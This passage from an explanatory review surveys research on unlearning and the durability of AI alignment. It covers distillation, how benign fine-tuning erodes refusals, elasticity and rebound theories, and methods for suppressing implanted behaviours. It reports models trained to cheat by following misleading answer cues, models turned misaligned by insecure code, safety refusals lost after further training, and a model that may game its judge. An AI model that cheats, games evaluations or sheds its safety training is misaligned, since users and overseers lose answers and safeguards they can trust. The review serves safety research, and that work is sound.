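*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to get a similar result with less compute. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The researchers first trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never acquired it, much like Rupa and Andy's clean teacher experiment. The model's behavior changed as intended, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability.

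In one experiment, a randomly initialized student trained on the outputs of an unlearned model learned that teacher's behavior but not the abilities the teacher was suppressing, and relearning became much slower. This makes sense because the student starts without any of the teacher's weights and receives only its outputs. If neither the teacher's text nor its probabilities reveal a fact, the student cannot learn it.

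Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, which damages what they store, and then repairs the copy by distillation. More noise makes the result harder to reverse, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as hard to reverse as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as the retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

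However, distillation might not remove a record of what the teacher avoids. If the aligned assistant gives "tqzvbrkm" a far lower probability than other random strings, a student trained to match the assistant's full probabilities could copy this pattern, and would then have a trace of the password without having seen the note. A student trained only on the assistant's text would be much less likely to pick it up, because that text would almost never include the password or similar strings.

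### What carries over to preference training

Several of these experiments used DPO as an unlearning method, so they are the most closely related to preference training. Yoon and colleagues compared DPO and refusal tuning, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know, with gradient ascent and NPO. Models trained with DPO or refusal tuning stopped giving the forgotten names sooner. But after a few steps of training on other authors' names, they gave nearly all the forgotten names again, while models trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer.

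Yang and colleagues found much the same on TOFU. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct text. After DPO had lowered the score from 90 to 20, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised it to 87 on the others. After gradient ascent, the same retraining raised it to only 49. DPO did better than gradient ascent on the celebrity questions, so which method does better depends on the data.

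The reason may be that, as with the film reviews, the model can satisfy DPO by changing a general feature. If the chosen response declines to answer and the rejected response gives a name, the model only has to become more likely to decline. It can make that change quickly, for all the authors at once, without losing any of the names.

Methods designed to remove content usually leave it in place, and ordinary preference training should remove even less because it targets the content less directly. An unlearning run may repeat the same few hundred texts until the model fails on all of them, whereas a preference dataset covers thousands of different prompts and the model may see each pair only once. Developers also try to keep the model close to the reference model during preference training.

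The evidence is weaker for behavior than for facts. Most unlearning experiments target separate pieces of information, such as names or exam answers, so researchers can retrain a model on some and test it on others. Rudeness can't be split up this way. A model retrained on ten insulting notes may learn to be insulting in general, so a new insult wouldn't show whether the old ability had survived. Researchers can still measure how quickly the model relearns, but to interpret that speed they need a comparison model that was never exposed to insults, which nobody can provide. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* comes closer with its arithmetic tasks, where researchers could compare a model whose ability had been suppressed with one that had never learned it.

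Unlearning experiments also cannot show whether a model learns new content from rejected responses, because in all of them the model first learned the content from text it was trained to produce, and researchers trained against it only afterward. The model was never trained to produce the password in the printer pair. It would be if a developer used Ren and Sutherland's remedy for the squeezing effect, which fine-tunes the model on both responses before DPO. Then, like the names of TOFU's fictitious authors, the password would probably still be in the weights after DPO, and a little training on notes of the same form might bring it out.

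## What returns when aligned models are trained further

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant again, for example to teach it about a company's products, and this can unintentionally bring back behavior that alignment had suppressed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of further fine-tuning made two assistants, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Harmful training data had the largest effect, but harmless instruction data also weakened refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their alignment, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with refusing, but they did not test either idea.

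Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

### Refusals weaken while harm stays recognizable

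Whether further training weakened refusals depended on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their seven main models with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and two similar datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21. Math problems from the GSM8K dataset and medical exam questions rarely did, although GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

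*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after further training on GSM8K, but the model kept refusing harmful requests in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement. Chance also plays a part, since the results of runs that differed only in their random seed were as much as 26 points apart.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models had forgotten which requests were harmful. They trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the probes unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Reusing the probes also tested whether the models still represented this distinction in the same way, which newly trained probes would not show. At the last token of the request, the probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all 138 versions, including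 one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

The internal vectors for harmful requests moved toward those for harmless ones at the last token before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between them, compared with 87% for the rest. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

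Some change at this position is normal, because fine-tuning trains the model to start its answers differently. A control probe for request length also lost separation there, but this decline tracked the loss of refusals less closely.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and probes can rely on phrasing. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern for requests from sources they hadn't used to train the probes, although the probes were less accurate on them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that audio language models keep detecting harm after harmless fine-tuning but refuse less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts a route to refusal near the model's output, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

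So these models appear to have lost part of the step from recognizing harm to refusing. This does not explain why so little training is enough to undo that step.

### Elasticity: the pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of alignment to the sizes of the training datasets. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal compressor uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training that makes a text more probable therefore reduces the number of bits needed to store it.

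A model with limited capacity can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves more bits by fitting the huge one well. Under simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues derive what happens when a little new data disturbs the model:

size of pretraining data × change in fit to it ≈ size of alignment data × change in fit to it

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. When they are pulled, the same force acts on both, but the soft spring accounts for nearly all of the stretch. They call the model's tendency to return to pretrained behavior elasticity.

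The argument is weakest when it applies the theorem to real fine-tuning. The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once, but fine-tuning happens after pretraining and usually includes none of the pretraining text. The theorem applies only if the model behaves as though it were still compressing that text, so the argument relies heavily on the experiments.

Ji and colleagues tested resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to stay as it is. They saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and collected each one's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, and vice versa. Training back toward the pretrained model gave a lower training loss than training away from it in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different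 target texts, so part of the difference could arise because earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers.

The better-known result is rebound, in which an aligned model quickly reverts when it is trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe data scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under the reversed training and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

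A higher starting score could explain a steeper drop, since the model has further to fall, but not a lower end point. The rebound was also stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

The experiments reversed the training with data that directly taught the opposite behavior, and they had no comparison model that skipped the positive stage. They therefore can't show how much of the fall was a return to pretrained behavior and how much was new learning, and they aren't a reason for developers to use less alignment data.

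In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with harmless data. They ranked examples from an instruction dataset by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the model. They then fine-tuned models on either 3,000 examples with large gradients or 3,000 with medium ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the large-gradient examples and to 5.8% after training on the medium-gradient ones.

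The large-gradient examples also left the model's output closer to the pretrained model's and further from the aligned model's, as elasticity predicts. Many were short-answer tasks that required much terser replies than the assistant usually gives. This suggests that changing the form of answers causes part of the damage. Evidence about the mechanism in the weights is weaker. The gradients of these examples pointed somewhat more toward the pretrained weights, but only in parts of the last layer, and those parts differed between the two models.

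### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same reversals without relying on the size of the pretraining data. They start from Ren and Sutherland's formula for how an update on one text changes the probability of another, and add up the update's effects on all aligned responses. The total splits into a driving force and a rebound force. The driving force comes from the new training data and pushes the model toward whichever kind of response those data resemble. The rebound force comes from the model's own current predictions.

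The simplest version has responses of a single token and an identity kernel, which means that training on one response directly changes only the logits of that prompt's tokens, with no spillover between similar ones. Let P be the probability that the model gives an aligned response. Among the aligned responses, a_i is the share of probability on response i, and b_i is the corresponding share among the others. The new training data contain response i with frequency d_i. For a small step of size η,

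change in P ≈ η · P(1 − P) · [ Σ d_i(a_i − b_i) − P·Σ a_i² + (1 − P)·Σ b_i² ]

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force, and the other two terms are the rebound force. A sum of squares is large when probability is concentrated on a few responses. The rebound occurs because each fine-tuning step raises the logits of responses in the data and lowers every response's logit in proportion to its current probability. The logits of the most probable responses therefore fall the most, unless those responses keep appearing in the data.

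Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same word, and its harmful responses are spread evenly over ten words. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If its refusals were also spread evenly over ten words, the force would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.08. If the new data favor neither kind of response, the driving force is zero, and the model that always refuses with the same word loses its alignment about eleven times as fast as the one with varied refusals.

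Unlike elasticity, this formula does not involve the pretrained model. If aligned and unaligned responses are equally concentrated, the rebound force pushes toward an even split between them, wherever the model started. The force also works in both directions, so a model trained to misbehave should lose that behavior quickly too. Huang and colleagues observed this when they trained misaligned models on harmless advice.

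They also tested the prediction about narrow data, using four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. One set repeated a single refusal sentence, another drew on ten sentences, a third contained responses written by a Qwen model, and the last contained those responses rewritten in ten styles. Starting from the same safety score, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. This happened even when the later training used only Alpaca, a more convincing test because Alpaca doesn't teach harmful answers. The practical lesson for developers is to vary the wording of refusals.

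### Faster learning the second time

A model can return to its original behavior and still differ from a model that never changed. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a model toward some behavior, reversed the training until its score was back at the starting level, and then repeated the first kind of training. In most experiments, the score after reversal had to be within half a percentage point of the starting score.

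Models learned the behavior faster the second time, and more training in the first stage made relearning faster. This held for safety, positive and negative sentiment, and misaligned advice. A head start in visible behavior can't explain the faster relearning, because the scores were matched.

After the reversal in the sentiment test, Huang and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the positive film reviews from the first stage. In one run with a first stage of 1,024 steps, the average log-probability per token was −2.874, compared with −3.000 for the starting model. Each token was about 13% more likely on average, even though the model no longer wrote positive reviews more often than at the start. This is possible because how often the model writes positive reviews depends only on their total probability, which can return to its old value while particular positive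 reviews stay more likely.

This is a trace of text the model had been trained to write, so it isn't evidence that models keep text they were trained against. The comparison probably also overstates the trace, because the starting model had not gone through the reversal. The reversal used negative film reviews, and learning to predict those may have made all film reviews more likely.

A fairer comparison is with a model that had only 128 steps of the first stage before its reversal. Its figure was −2.893, so the longer first stage made each token only about 2% more likely. In the safety test, the increase was about 12%. Even these differences may be partly due to the longer reversal that followed the longer first stage.

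The theory and experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues leave DPO to future work, so it is an open question whether lowering a response's probability leaves a similar trace.

### Suppressing an implanted behavior

If suppressed behavior can return this easily, developers need to know which training methods keep it suppressed. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They implanted one of two kinds of bad behavior in a model, suppressed it and then trained the model further.

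One implanted behavior was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,000 questions, most of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had chosen it. The models learned to follow the cue. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a cue but switches to the cued wrong answer with one. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate was 26.1% before this training and 70.3% after it, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

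The other behavior, emergent misalignment, had no specific cue. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned.

He and colleagues then tried to suppress each behavior, starting with these three standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning showed the model good answers. For cheating, these were 1,000 questions with misleading cues, honest reasoning and correct answers. For misalignment, they were 500 general safety examples, because there was no cue to target.
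- GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, rewarded correct or well-aligned answers and penalized bad ones.
- Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the implanted training data, while the model continued to train on some normal examples.

They suspected that these methods leave the model poorly prepared for responses that have already started badly. Once GRPO has mostly suppressed a behavior, the model's own answers almost always start well, so it rarely trains on a bad opening. Qi and others had earlier found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

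Their own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), supplies the missing situations. It collects bad responses from the implanted model, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there. GRPO rewards continuations that recover and penalizes those that don't. In the printer example, PEARL might give the model an opening that already calls Dana useless, and reward it for apologizing and sending her to the help desk. The model is updated only on the continuation, so the method doesn't directly make the supplied insult more or less likely.

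### Which methods held

For each suppressed model, He and colleagues ran two kinds of further training. One used the data that had implanted the behavior, and the other used ordinary math and coding problems with worked solutions. The table gives exploit rates for cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 implanting examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
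|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL held up best, but more than a fifth of the answers still switched after training on the implanting data. Gradient ascent had little effect even before this training, leaving an exploit rate of 44.7%.

Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were less clear. After 2,000 implanting examples, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL. Gradient ascent lowered the exploit rate to 0.6%, but it did so by breaking the model rather than making it honest, since the model then answered fewer than 1% of the questions with cues correctly. GRPO alone failed, with an exploit rate of 74.8%. Training on the reasoning data then lowered that rate to 5.2%, so ordinary training can also displace a bad behavior.

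The methods differed more on emergent misalignment. The next table shows the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B as He and colleagues trained it on insecure code again. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the original 6,000. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first.

| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
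|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, without suppression | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Another version of gradient ascent trained against the implanted model's own misaligned answers. This is the most direct way to train against bad outputs, but it left 32.1% of answers misaligned, no better than before. Further training on the reasoning data did not bring misalignment back in any of the suppressed models tested. In the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning, it reduced misalignment from 3.6% to 0.9%.

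Exposure to bad openings doesn't fully explain PEARL's advantage. He et al. used the same openings in supervised fine-tuning, with a fixed correction to imitate, and misalignment still rose from 1.6% to 12.5% over 18,000 examples. Generating more answers helps, but it doesn't fully explain the advantage either. Without the initial round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO reached 3.2% with a third as many answers per prompt as PEARL and 1.5% with the same number, while PEARL stayed at about 0.1%.

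PEARL was rewarded by the same judge model that scored the results, so it could have learned to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly. The ranking was similar with other judges and on 48 questions that He and colleagues had not used in training. They recommend assessing a method by how well it suppresses the behavior, how long the suppression lasts and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

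The models learned these behaviors from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. A habit learned from much more text during pretraining may be harder to suppress. Unlearning likewise looks more robust for facts that researchers added by fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining.

### Relearning or recovery?

The untouched model in the second table is a control, because it had never been trained on insecure code before. Its misalignment rate starts at 1.5%, the normal level, and rises by 25 percentage points, so the insecure code was enough to teach the behavior by itself. The rate for the model suppressed with supervised fine-tuning rises by only 11 points. If the old misalignment had still been present but hidden, we would expect the suppressed model to become misaligned faster than the untouched one, but it was slower.

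That doesn't show that suppression removed the behavior. The suppressed models had also trained on safety examples, which may have protected them against new bad data as well as old. A better control would be an untouched model that received the same safety training before the insecure code.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues that models become misaligned faster the second time. The results may differ because the two studies reversed the misalignment differently. Huang and colleagues stopped as soon as the model's behavior returned to its starting level, whereas He and colleagues ran a fixed amount of safety training on a different kind of data. A hidden trace of the earlier misalignment could remain in both cases but speed up relearning only when little else counteracts it.

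For cheating, the closest control is the implanted model, which was made by training an untouched model on the same 2,000 examples. It reached 70.3% after three passes through them, whereas the suppressed models had only one. Without an untouched model given a single pass, the rise to 35.5% could be recovery, new learning or both. The reasoning data are more informative because they contained no misleading cues and so could hardly have taught the model to cheat. Even so, the exploit rate after supervised fine-tuning rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. This is well below the untouched model's 26.1%, so the model may have been drifting back to its original tendency rather than recovering the implanted one.

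### Four explanations of a return

When a suppressed behavior comes back, there are at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different control.

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The old ability was intact | Further training on data that could not have taught the behavior |
| The model unlearned refusal | A check on whether it still recognizes harm and could already give the answer |
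| The new data taught the behavior | An untouched model trained on the same data |
| Rejected examples had taught the behavior | A copy aligned without those examples, with content found nowhere else |

Further training often undoes refusal in a model that never lost the ability to give harmful answers. If a model starts giving harmful answers after training on math problems, it must already have been able to write them, and something that blocked them must have weakened. Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence that both are true. Their fine-tuning data were harmless, many fine-tuned versions kept refusing, and the probes located the change just before the answer. The toxic vectors that survive DPO are further evidence that the ability was there all along.

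The elasticity experiments cannot separate recovery from new learning, because the reversed training taught the opposite behavior and every model had gone through the positive stage. Huang and colleagues separate the two better by reversing safety training with Alpaca. But their models had already trained on Alpaca, so they might return to it unusually fast for the reason the three-stage test identifies. This applies to all four sets of refusals, so it doesn't explain why the narrower ones failed sooner.

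None of these experiments tests whether rejected examples had taught the models the behavior. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues aligned their models only by training them to imitate responses. He and colleagues used penalties, but only after training the models to produce the bad behavior. The chat models that Cao and colleagues used may well have seen harmful text in rejected responses during their original alignment, but pretraining alone could have taught them that kind of content. For a specialized topic, researchers could run the test by filtering the content out of the pretraining data.

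An experiment with invented content would take fewer resources. Researchers could take a model trained on the printer pair and a control copy trained with a different password, fine-tune both on the same harmless notes, and measure whether each came to favor its own password over the other's.

Roger's password experiment came closest to testing whether unrelated training brings back suppressed outputs, but its last phase rewarded the model for reciting most of the passwords it had learned to avoid. Nobody seems to have tried further training on data that contain no passwords, which is the version a developer would be most likely to run by accident.
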